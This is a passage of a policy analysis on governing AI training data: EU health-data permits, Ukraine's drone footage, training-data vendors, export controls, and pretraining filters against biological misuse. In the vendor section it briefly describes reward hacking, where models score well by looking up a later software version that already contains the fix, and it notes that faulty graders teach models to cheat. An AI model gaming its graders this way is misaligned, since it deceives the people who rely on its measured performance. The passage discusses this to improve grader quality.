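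Existing ways of sharing health data will continue under their own rules, as *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) explains. An Atlantic Council analysis therefore overstates the regulation's reach when it describes all secondary use as having to go through public or supervised infrastructure. If the access body refused the Lyon company, a hospital could still supply records under a direct agreement that complied with data protection law. The company could also look for records outside Europe. A refusal would deny it a uniquely broad source of European data, which matters a great deal for a rare disease but perhaps not much for heart failure.

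### Training inside the secure environment

With a permit, the Lyon team logs in to the secure processing environment that holds the records. If the team has shown that anonymised data would not be enough, it gets pseudonymised records, which have no names or addresses but still describe individual patients. Schlünder and colleagues explain that the team can use approved tools such as Python but can't install software itself, and that some environments may lack the specialised chips needed for heavy computation. A heart-failure model may need few of these chips, but a large language model would need far more than most health agencies are likely to own.

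The regulation requires identifiable logs of both access and activity, so the operator should have a detailed view of the training. But *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026), written by people who design these environments, calls the recording of all user activity "highly contentious" and says very few existing services do it. It argues that the practice violates researchers' privacy and produces huge logs that are hard to analyse. Some programs can also manipulate data in memory without leaving a useful trace.

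Several of these specialists work for organisations that run secure environments and would have to pay for the logging, but their technical objections are reasonable. An operator that wanted to track AI training could record much less by logging only the training jobs, with the program and data used, the computing time and a digital fingerprint of the resulting weights for each.

An access body that finds a violation can revoke the permit, halt the work and exclude the user from the system for up to five years. It can also fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for four serious breaches: using the data for a prohibited purpose, extracting personal data, trying to re-identify patients and defying an enforcement order. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so the largest developers would face much larger fines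 than a data seller faces for losing a registration certificate.

A permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once for up to ten more. The operator must delete the records from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry. By then the company will probably want its model outside the environment.

### Whether the trained model may leave

In the EUR-Lex text, the article on secure environments has no separate rule for trained models. Users may download only non-personal health data, and the access body must review every download request. A user can therefore download a model if the access body is satisfied that it contains no personal data. TEHDAS2 is the EU-funded project preparing the system. Under its *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on data minimisation, pseudonymisation, anonymisation* (2026), the user and the access body both assess the privacy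 risk, and the access body makes the final decision.

A table of averages is easy to review, since a reviewer can check that no figure describes only two or three patients. A trained model is much harder. A network with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading the individual numbers. Yet models retain traces of individual records. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports research in which larger training sets made it harder to identify the data a model had learned from, but the datasets needed to remove the vulnerability this way would have been impractically large.

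Testers can look for these traces with a membership inference attack. They give the model some records from its training data and some similar records from outside it. Most models make more confident predictions on the records they trained on, according to *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* from HIC Services, which runs a secure environment in Scotland. If the difference is large enough, an outsider who already has some information about a patient could work out that the patient was in the dataset. If everyone in the dataset had the same disease, that could reveal the patient's diagnosis. HIC Services may carry out this attack before releasing a model.

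European data protection authorities have reached a similar position. Their joint board, the EDPB (2024), concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so regulators must assess claims of anonymity case by case. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, from the French regulator CNIL, summarises the board's test, under which a model is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that anyone could identify people from its parameters or extract their data by querying it. The decision chart from CNIL (2026) recommends testing this in most cases by attacking the model. If a significant risk remains, data protection law applies to the model itself.

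Some research platforms avoid the problem by restricting which models can leave. The *AI/ML Model Requirements* of Vivli, a platform that shares clinical-trial data, allow users to export only "traditional" models, such as lasso regression, and exclude any trained on data that could still be linked to individuals. Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report* advises researchers to minimise exports without hindering science. It also gives three good reasons to export a model: publishing it so that others can check the work, training it further on outside data, and using it in clinics, where a model confined to the secure environment would be of little use.

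Lehväslaiho and colleagues doubt that access bodies can review everything. They point out that the regulation doesn't specify how to verify that results are anonymous, a task they say ranges from straightforward to "outright impossible". An access body would need experts in every field of health research. Lehväslaiho and colleagues would prefer to train researchers, catch obvious mistakes automatically and keep a copy of everything exported in case a concern arises later. The European Commission could settle some of this in the technical rules it must adopt by March 2027.

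An archive of exported models would also help AI safety, because investigators could examine a model years later or compare it with one found elsewhere. The review would help much less, because it checks only for personal data and so could pass a model that is good at designing poisons. The access body's main chance to prevent such a model is when it reads the application, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

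The access body's powers over an exported model are also uncertain. The regulation prohibits certain uses of health data obtained through a permit, but it's unclear whether those prohibitions would cover someone who later retrained an anonymous model for another purpose. The access body could use specific permit conditions to limit further training or sharing. But users must publish their "results or output" within 18 months of finishing. If that included the weights, the regulation would require the company to publish them even if the access body wanted to restrict their use.

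### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has more freedom to choose its users. On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian companies and allied countries could train AI models on millions of drone videos and other battlefield data. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that partners may not take possession of the videos. The ministry's Centre for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies (named in Particle.news' *Ukraine Opens Secure Battlefield Data to Allies for AI Training*) manages the data and can change or withdraw a partner's access.

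The ministry describes the collection as millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Annotated images are labeled with what they show, such as a tank or a gun. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes videos of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including some in which drivers swerve to escape a drone. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* indicates how fast new material arrives.

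Each company receives controlled access only to data chosen for its needs, while the full database stays with the government, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. The ministry could therefore let one company train on images of armoured vehicles without giving it any data on air defences.

Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that will let it train models on the database of Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian military AI platform. A defence source quoted in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) said Britain might use the data for decision support and for identifying targets.

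Partners want this footage because electronic jamming defeats many drones by cutting the radio link to the pilot. A model that can recognise and follow a target lets the drone continue without the link. The model has to run on the drone itself, so its weights must leave the ministry's platform before the weapon can be used. Steckler and Winter-Levy describe no equivalent of the European review of downloads. Partners keep coming back because they need new footage as both armies change their equipment and tactics.

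Fedorov has called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries, as OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* reports. But Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that a country so dependent on its partners can't credibly threaten to cut them off, because doing so would probably hurt it more than them. Ukraine can instead make its data part of projects that both sides want to continue. In return, it hopes to develop its own autonomous drones faster and keep receiving military support.

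Partners also have alternatives, since the United States and Israel have their own combat data and synthetic data is improving. Steckler and Winter-Levy reply that the American and Israeli data comes mostly from overhead surveillance and from fighting much weaker opponents, so it can't replace a record of conventional war between two armies with large numbers of drones. That seems right for now, but after a lasting ceasefire, Ukraine's very large archive would become less valuable each year.

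The ministry's control affects safety in one way, because the ministry can withhold data for autonomous weapons from governments and companies it distrusts. It has little reason to go further, since Ukraine wants these weapons to improve quickly. None of the terms that Steckler and Winter-Levy report limits how independently the weapons may act.

### Stock, flow and the stages of training

*How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, a Substack post by guywj, draws on cases like this to distinguish stocks of data from flows. A stock is a fixed collection, such as an archive of satellite images. Once a developer has trained on it, the owner can't take back what the model learned and has nothing more to withhold. A flow is data that keeps arriving, so the owner can withhold the next instalment.

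A continuing flow of data gives its owner lasting leverage only if one institution controls access. Factory sensors produce new readings constantly, but they belong to thousands of companies, so a developer refused by one can ask another. Scientific data is often hard to control because it is shared openly. Researchers around the world contributed to the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, because it was open to everyone, so no country could restrict it. Google DeepMind used the collection to train AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures. guywj concludes that the most useful datasets are often the hardest for a country to control.

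A steady supply of new data gives its owner leverage only if old data also loses its value. Hospitals record new patients every day, but this year's cases of heart failure look much like last year's, so a model trained on the older records should still work well. By this standard, Europe's health records are closer to a stock than their daily growth suggests. Drone footage ages faster. According to guywj, who gives no measurement, a model trained on footage from 2023 is materially less useful against the jamming of 2025.

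The owner's leverage also depends on the stage at which a developer uses the data. It's weakest in pre-training, because what the model learns from the data is stored in its weights, which the developer can keep indefinitely. Any one dataset is likely to be a small part of the trillions of tokens used, so refusing access may hardly affect a general model. Developers would also be reluctant to pre-train a leading model inside a government's secure environment because their weights would sit on someone else's machine. They would avoid China's trusted data spaces for the same reason.

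Fine-tuning gives the data's owner more chances to refuse access. A drone company might adapt its vision model to new camouflage every few months and need the ministry's permission to use the data each time. But if the ministry refuses, the company still has the previous version. It may also need fewer updates as general models get better at recognising things they have rarely seen.

In live lookup, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, a model retrieves information from a database each time it answers a question. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might check a patient's current prescriptions before suggesting a drug. Live lookup is the most controllable of the ordinary ways to supply data to a model, because the owner keeps the database, can record every query and can cut off access immediately. But users can save the answers they have already received, and cutting off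 access doesn't remove skills the model has already learned, such as how to design molecules.

Finally, a model in use produces deployment data, the record of where it succeeds, where it fails and how people correct it. A hospital could log every case in which a doctor overruled the heart-failure model, and the Ukrainian army could record which drones missed their targets. Developers need this information to improve the next version, so the institution using the model can offer them new data even if they already have all the older data. The institution loses that advantage if the model runs on the developer's servers and the contract lets the developer keep the logs.

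### One training run on NHS records

British policy papers often present the records of the National Health Service (NHS) as a national asset for AI. The records cover a large population, grow continuously and are publicly held, though Britain has not combined them in a single dataset. guywj thinks they could give Britain real leverage, but warns that a leading developer might learn so much from one large training run that it wouldn't need updates for years.

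A hypothetical example shows how much the terms matter. Suppose a developer earns £100 million a year from a diagnostic model trained on NHS records, as long as the model is up to date. If the NHS refuses further access, each year's earnings are 3 per cent lower than the previous year's, so the developer's loss in year *n* is £100 million × (1 − 0.97ⁿ). The same formula applies to data that ages faster, with a higher rate.

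| Situation when the NHS refuses access | Developer's loss in year 1 | Loss in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has not started | £100m | £100m |
| Developer has the model, which loses 3% of its value a year | £3m | £14m |
| The same, but the model loses 40% a year | £40m | £92m |
| Model loses 3% a year and also needs live patient records for 80% of its value | £81m | £83m |
| Model has never left NHS computers | £100m | £100m |

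The NHS could demand a great deal before the training run but very little the day after. Even five years later, the developer would lose only £14 million a year by walking away. So if the NHS wants a share of the profits, free use of the model or limits on its purpose, it has to obtain them before training begins.

guywj recommends training on NHS infrastructure and making the deal an ongoing relationship. The first condition doesn't help much by itself. If the developer can take the weights home afterwards, it's in the position shown in the second row. The NHS keeps its full hold only if the weights stay too, and then it doesn't matter whether the records are a stock or a flow. Developers might accept this for a specialised diagnostic model, but probably not for their best general one.

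The table also makes the threat look easier to carry out than it would be. If doctors relied on the model, withdrawing it would harm NHS patients as well as the developer, much as Ukraine would harm itself by cutting off its allies.

The weights matter even more for safety than these sums suggest. A developer that loses access to new records has a commercial reason to negotiate, but someone misusing the model may not care that it's a few years out of date. Continued access to data can help a government keep a cooperative partner, but the government needs control of the model to stop an uncooperative one.

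### India's AIKosh

AIKosh, the Indian government's platform for AI datasets and models, lets users download many of its datasets. The IndiaAI division of the electronics and information technology ministry runs it. In March 2025 AIKosh had more than 300 datasets from over ten organisations, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament (2025). The government had no plans to charge for data. The platform is for non-personal and anonymised data, which needs less protection than hospital records.

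AIKosh has more information about its users than an ordinary open-data portal does. Anyone can browse, but downloading requires an account, which the platform authenticates through a government identity service. AIKosh's *Privacy Policy* lists names, addresses, identity documents, employers and supervisors' details among the information it may collect. The platform also logs how registered users interact with its datasets and tools. The policy doesn't list the purpose of a download or the model a user intends to train.

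Contributors choose who can have their data. AIKosh's *Terms of Use* let any registered user download an "open" dataset, while a "restricted" one requires the contributor's explicit consent. A contributor could ask about the user's project before consenting. The platform may also give contributors the name and email address of anyone who downloads their data, so they can follow up.

Users who upload a model to AIKosh can link it to the datasets they used, which lets others see where the data went. This comes close to a record of what happened in training, but linking is voluntary and AIKosh doesn't verify the links, so a developer can hide the use of a dataset by leaving it out.

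AIKosh can do very little after a user downloads a dataset. Its terms disclaim responsibility for users who break a dataset's licence, and they leave disputes to the people involved. AIKosh can close an account at any time, with or without a reason, which prevents further downloads but doesn't affect files the user already has. The dataset's contributor would have to find out that someone had trained a model on the data and then enforce the licence.

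AIKosh already has a workspace where users can analyse data and build models online. Its operators could offer sensitive datasets only there and disable downloading, which would give them some of the control that a secure processing environment provides. They would then have to pay for the computing power and decide which models could leave, which is a lot of expense and work for data that is mostly meant to spread as widely as possible.

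## Private training-data vendors and proposals to control their sales

Much of the data behind recent models exists only because AI developers ordered it from specialist companies under private contracts, unlike hospital records or military footage of attacks, which are produced whether or not anyone trains a model on them. The best-known vendors, including Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Scale AI, are American and can sell data without going through an exchange or permit office. A government that wanted to control this market would have to regulate the vendors themselves.

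### What the vendors make

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at vendors and AI developers. Their examples of training environments include copies of Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal and Excel. For the Excel copy, a vendor programs a working spreadsheet that a model can operate. The vendor then writes tasks, such as turning a sheet of raw sales into a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares each attempt with a reference answer. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

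To create good tasks, vendors need people who know the work. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how Mercor recruited 256 professionals, including former bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, for a single set of tests. They averaged nearly 13 years' experience and spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software. Vendors also sell demonstrations written by such experts.

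Developers keep ordering new tasks because a model learns from a task only while some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent at the start, and a developer might discard the task once the rate reached about 70 per cent. The developer then works out what the model still can't do and orders harder tasks. In guywj's terms, this is a flow of data that loses its value quickly, so a vendor that refuses the next order can slow a developer down.

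The grader is the hardest part because models find ways to score well without doing the task, such as by looking up a later version of a software project that already contains the fix. Engineers call this reward hacking, and interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality. One founder said checking for it took "many many iterations".

### Prices and market power

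Vendors seldom publish prices or sales, so most figures come from interviews, press reports or estimates by people in the industry. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) gives one of the larger estimates, which covers all kinds of labelled and expert-made data.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
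| A high-quality copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive sale | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two vendors' founders, independently |
| Each leading AI lab's spending on data vendors | About $1 billion a year | Hovde's white paper |
| Four American vendors' share of the market | Over 75 per cent | An industry count that Dagher cites |
| Six largest Chinese labs' spending with American vendors | About $500 million a year | Forbes, from two people in the industry |

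These sums are small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. They also cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A bad task therefore usually wastes more money on computing than on its purchase, so developers have good reason to pay extra for reliable ones.

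Dagher argues that the leading vendors are hard to replace because they have learned to manage thousands of experts without losing quality. In support, Dagher cites Epoch AI as concluding that maintaining quality at scale is "the number one bottleneck". That remark came from one vendor's founder, though other interviewees said much the same. The vendors are also consolidating. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had bought a smaller training start-up while negotiating to double its valuation.

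The vendors' position is far from secure. New vendors keep appearing, and one founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" by developers, who save the vendor's margin and keep their plans private by producing the data themselves. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, describes the vendors as important to AI but not absolutely crucial, and notes that customers have sometimes cut their spending.

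Dagher also treats the price of exclusivity as a sign of how much developers value data their rivals lack. A more ordinary explanation is that a vendor who could sell the same environment to four or five developers has to charge an exclusive buyer four or five times as much to earn the same money. On that reading, the price mostly reflects how easy the product is to resell, and an extra sale to a Chinese developer costs the vendor almost nothing.

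### Chinese customers and Chinese vendors

Chinese developers have become regular customers of private training-data vendors. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes a figure of $500 million for the market, based on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports that this figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate estimate for training environments.

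Vendors depend on Chinese customers to very different degrees. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from them, according to Roko's Basilisk, while Mercor got about 2 per cent of its revenue from them in the second quarter. In December Mercor's chief executive put the share below 1 per cent, Kulikova reports in *Billionaires of the AI Market Fall Out over Mercor*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company still plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win more Chinese developers.

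It is hard to say how much the purchases improve Chinese models. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that major capability gains now come from more reinforcement learning, which needs a supply of tasks. Dagher quotes SemiAnalysis saying environments from Surge "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is an informed outsider's belief that neither developer has confirmed.

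One reason for Chinese developers to buy from American vendors is the state of the Chinese market. Z Finance's *The Hidden World of Large-Model Data* (2026), drawing on earlier Chinese press reports, describes a leading Beijing developer that budgeted 5 million yuan for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming, or 50 yuan for each. The first contractor kept nearly 40 per cent and passed the work on at 30 yuan an item. The next kept about half of that and split the job among campus agents. The students who wrote the answers got between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item, or 3 to 6 per cent of the developer's price.

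The developer usually inspected only 3 to 5 per cent of a delivery, so contractors carefully prepared the first 5 per cent and filled the other 95 per cent with script-generated text. Some vendors sell almost nothing but synthetic data. Others use large numbers of accounts to collect long chains of reasoning from foreign models, then clean up the text and sell it as advanced training data. A purchasing manager told Z Finance that outside vendors also shield the large companies from work that is legally doubtful on copyright and privacy grounds.

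Buyers have responded with ablation tests, in which they train a model with and without a vendor's data and compare the results. They permanently drop vendors whose data adds nothing. China's official standards recommend the same kind of test, but private buyers seem to run it far more often than the national platform does. Many buyers still judge a sample by eye or try it on a very small model, however, and the same batch can pass at one company and fail at another.

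Z Finance estimates that Chinese developers budget between one and two billion yuan for the most advanced data. The estimated $500 million of purchases from America would be about 3.4 billion yuan, so either much of that money goes on more routine labelling or one of the estimates is wrong. According to both sources, developers arrange these purchases privately, so the exchanges' operators learn little about the data that matters most to leading models.

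### Extending the American bulk-data rule

Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, wants to use an existing law to stop the American sales. In February 2024, President Biden issued Executive Order 14117, which declared it a national security threat for China and other "countries of concern" to acquire Americans' personal data in bulk. By April 2025, the Justice Department had turned the order into a regulation, the Data Security Program. A data broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company now faces civil and criminal penalties.

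Training environments fall outside this regulation because, as Dagher explains, Section 202.249 excludes data that does not relate to an individual, even if it is a trade secret. A vendor can therefore lawfully sell a Chinese developer a copy of Excel with a thousand tasks, but not a list of Americans' movements.

Dagher proposes a new executive order that would treat the supply of AI development services to countries of concern as a national emergency. The Justice Department would then write a rule with four main parts:

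- It would cover named kinds of product, from experts' written reasoning to reinforcement learning environments, and officials could update the list.
- It would bar direct sales to listed Chinese AI developers.
- For every other buyer, a know-your-customer rule would require the vendor to establish who owns the customer and what the data will train. A vendor that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.
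- It would exempt datasets and environments that are open to the public.

The exemption exists mainly for legal reasons. The emergency powers behind the order do not cover "informational materials", and a ban on publishing data could violate the First Amendment. Dagher therefore aims the rule at data made to a customer's specification, which looks more like a service than a publication.

The idea has gained political support since Dagher published it in September. Guancha's *Only 2 Per Cent of Revenue Comes from China* (2026) reports that a week earlier Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, had demanded that vendors choose between Chinese customers and American government contracts. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) presents the demand as a sign of American insecurity. In November a joint report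 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says the two committees recommended that Congress examine the sales, which falls well short of a ban. Fenkell works for Scale AI, which says it has always refused to sell data to Chinese labs. A ban would cost Scale nothing and would hurt several of its rivals.

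### Few sellers, few buyers

Dagher answers the objection that data can't be contained by arguing that this market has only a few large vendors, each with a handful of well-known customers, so checking customers is much easier than it would be for a chatbot with millions of users. Under American law, whistleblowers who report forbidden sales also receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, and the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might report one. Dagher concedes that some data would still reach China but thinks it is worth raising the cost of getting it, as with smuggled chips.

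Suppose a listed Chinese developer secretly controls a new company in Singapore, which orders 1,000 programming tasks from an American vendor. A start-up that places a million-dollar order but has no models of its own should look suspicious, and the vendor would have to find out who controls it. The vendor would find it harder to determine what the data will train. Barber and Denain found that vendors don't always know how customers use their environments, and one founder thought it would be "pretty hard" to say.

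If the order gets through, the front company can send the files to China in minutes, because an environment is software and usually comes in a standard package that runs on other machines. The objection is therefore largely right for a finished product. It is weaker for the service around the product, because the Chinese developer needs to explain where its model fails, try out drafts and ask for corrections through a company that is pretending to train something else. Each round gives the vendor another chance to notice the deception.

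The argument that there are few sellers has a larger gap, because it counts only American ones. Palazzolo reports that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the business, increasingly serves Chinese model builders. Z Finance describes Chinese vendors less than a year old with valuations of $2 billion or more. An American ban would send customers to these vendors, which could hire some of the experts who work for American ones. Allied governments would have to adopt similar rules to cover companies like Appen, as the Dutch government did for lithography machines, and the ban would still not cover vendors in China.

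A ban would also cut off useful information, because custom orders show what data a developer lacks, as do the requests that buyers post on Chinese exchanges. Roko's Basilisk reports that Tencent asked American vendors for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Few other sources would show a Chinese developer's priorities as clearly. Hovde's proposal preserves more of this information. It would have the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers American export controls, monitor the vendors and the movement of data across borders.

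### If safety were the aim

Dagher and Hausenloy and colleagues both propose know-your-customer rules for data vendors, but the rules would work quite differently and serve different purposes. Dagher's proposal is meant to protect an American lead, while Hausenloy and colleagues want to keep anyone from developing a dangerous model in secret.

| | Dagher | Hausenloy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
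| Which buyers matter | Chinese developers and anyone buying for them | Any developer |
| What triggers a check | A sale of custom training data | A purchase above a threshold that regulators set according to risk |
| What the vendor establishes | The customer's owner and what the data will train | The customer's identity, confirmed by an independent source |
| What follows | The vendor refuses forbidden sales | The vendor keeps records and tells the government who requested certain datasets |

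Hausenloy and colleagues model their duty on the checks banks make against money laundering. The duty would give the government visibility. They treat refusing sales as a separate measure, with licences and background checks for dangerous datasets. Their threshold could depend partly on the quantity of data, but quantity is as poor a guide to danger for training tasks as it is for other fine-tuning data.

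A rule designed for safety would depend first on the subject of the data. Tencent's request, for example, included tasks in finance, which pose little danger, and tasks in cybersecurity and improving AI systems, which deserve scrutiny whoever orders them. Dagher's rule would stop a listed Chinese company from buying any of these, but would let an American start-up buy them all for itself. Unless officials made an exception, it would also stop vendors from selling Chinese developers data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

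The exemption for public data would also need to change. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) presents Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, where developers share environments openly. Open sharing is harmless for most subjects and helps smaller research groups. But publishing an environment that taught a model to design pathogens would be worse than selling it privately, because nobody could check who used it. A safety rule would therefore have to cover some publications, which in the United States would raise the constitutional problem that Dagher designed the exemption to avoid.

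Regulators could also ask vendors to meet a standard for graders. A faulty grader rewards a model for cheating during training, and the model may then cheat on other tasks. Vendors and their customers already want to prevent this for commercial reasons, so a requirement to test graders and disclose known faults might meet less resistance than a ban on sales. The requirement would help only with purchased environments. A reporting duty like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose would be needed for developers who build their own.

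The two aims overlap in cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that anyone can download the weights of a model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, and strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee also cites an American developer's finding that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own. If purchased environments speed up the release of such models, restricting sales of those environments gives defenders more time. This is a reasonable safety argument for controlling cybersecurity data, but it doesn't support banning sales of other training data, such as spreadsheet exercises.

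### China's own export limits

In July 2026 China's commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting the transfer of training data abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The talks also covered limits on foreigners' downloads of advanced models. China could add any new limits to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make them less competitive abroad.

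The reports don't define the data at issue. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies*, an automatically generated summary, calls it "key training data". Four months later, the House committees still described limits on overseas access to China's best models as "reportedly considered" by Beijing, and the ministry had apparently not announced a decision on training data either.

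Such limits would probably have a modest effect on American developers, who have better vendors at home. They might matter more in robotics, where China is building large collections of recorded movements. They could also complicate Chinese purchases from America, because a developer that orders custom tasks has to show the vendor examples of its model's failures, and officials could decide that those examples are key data.

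### What a refused buyer could use instead

Scraping is the cheapest substitute but has become the least adequate. Science and Technology Daily's *Large-Model Competition Enters Its Second Half* (2026) notes that public pages lack professional knowledge and contain more and more AI-generated text. Chinese developers also have relatively little Chinese text to scrape. Z Finance puts Chinese pages at about 1.3 per cent of the public web and English pages at over 52 per cent. Scraping works best for programming, because a public software project with a known fault and a set of tests already contains most of what a training task needs.

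Companies with many users can turn their users' activity into training tasks. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a programming assistant. Z Finance cites a report that nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data. But in-house collection has limits. In June 2026, after privacy complaints, Meta paused a programme that trained AI on its employees' work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). A developer also has no users in a field its product hasn't entered, which is often where it most needs data.

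The vendors themselves now rely heavily on synthetic data. Dagher reports that Mercor's chief executive has said the company spends more on running models than on its own staff. Science and Technology Daily describes a project in which Snorkel AI and a New York cancer centre used software to label patient records. Specialists wrote eight rules and labelled 3,200 real records to check the results, and the finished model classified patients with 93 per cent accuracy. The method greatly reduced the experts' work but still needed them. It also takes computing power, which Chinese developers are already short of.

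The last substitute is another company's model. In distillation, a developer queries a stronger model many times and trains its own on the answers. MeriTalk reports that the White House accused Chinese companies in April 2026 of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Mahmood's written testimony to the House select committee on China describes an earlier memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of the same practice. Distillation is cheap, and Z Finance says it can quickly bring a model to 80 or 90 per cent of the leader's performance. It helps much less in overtaking the leader. American companies have also tightened their checks on suspicious accounts. A ban on data sales would make distillation more attractive, so the ban would achieve little unless those checks held.

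A rough calculation suggests what an American vendor's refusal to sell would cost a Chinese developer. Suppose the developer planned to buy 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and spend $2,400 on computing for each, for a total of $3.4 million. Z Finance gives a price of about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500, for a complex work record from a Chinese vendor. If the developer could buy equally good tasks at that price, its total would rise by 15 per cent. If half the tasks were useless and it had to buy twice as many, the total would rise by 59 per cent, plus the cost of identifying the useless ones. A large developer could afford either increase, but would lose time testing the new supplier's work.

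## Dangerous biological data: where controlling a dataset bears on safety

Laboratory measurements of a dangerous virus are much harder to replace than spreadsheet exercises, which a developer refused by one vendor can usually buy from another. Replacing the measurements would require repeating the experiments with trained staff and suitable facilities. Such data also bears directly on one of the gravest risks from AI, that a model could help someone create a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. Premises 4 and 5 are therefore more likely to hold for this data than for most other training data.

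Two kinds of model could learn from dangerous biological data. General language models learn biology from papers and textbooks, while biological models train on data about the molecules themselves. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by guessing letters hidden during training. Researchers use biological models to design drugs and vaccines. These models are small and fairly cheap to train, and their developers typically publish the weights. After that, nobody can monitor how people use a model or reliably block its outputs, so keeping hazardous material out of the training data is one of the few remaining protections.

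### What models lose when developers withhold data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this protection on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that can serve either medicine or weapons. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, and about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents met that test. In one version, a small classification model then screened the flagged documents from the final phase of training and passed almost half of them as harmless.

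The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on a multiple-choice test of knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose only protection came from post-training.

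*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. On a test of harmful capabilities, the model's margin over random guessing fell by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities.

It is unclear how well these results apply to the most capable models. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25 per cent. A much stronger model might work out some of what its developer had removed from the training data.

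The best-known case of excluding dangerous data from a biological model is Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from all forms of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. The developers of the protein model ESM3 withheld viral proteins from its open version, with a similar result. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to tell how much ability the exclusion had removed.

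In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a different family of models. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on the full database and others on versions without narrower or wider sets of viral proteins.

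Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their performance on others. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins also grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent as much for non-viral proteins.

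A narrow filter had much of the effect of a broad one. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8 per cent of the database. Removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses took out 0.11 per cent, yet in models with 650 million weights it caused nearly two-thirds as much loss in predicting viral sequences. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict as little data as possible.

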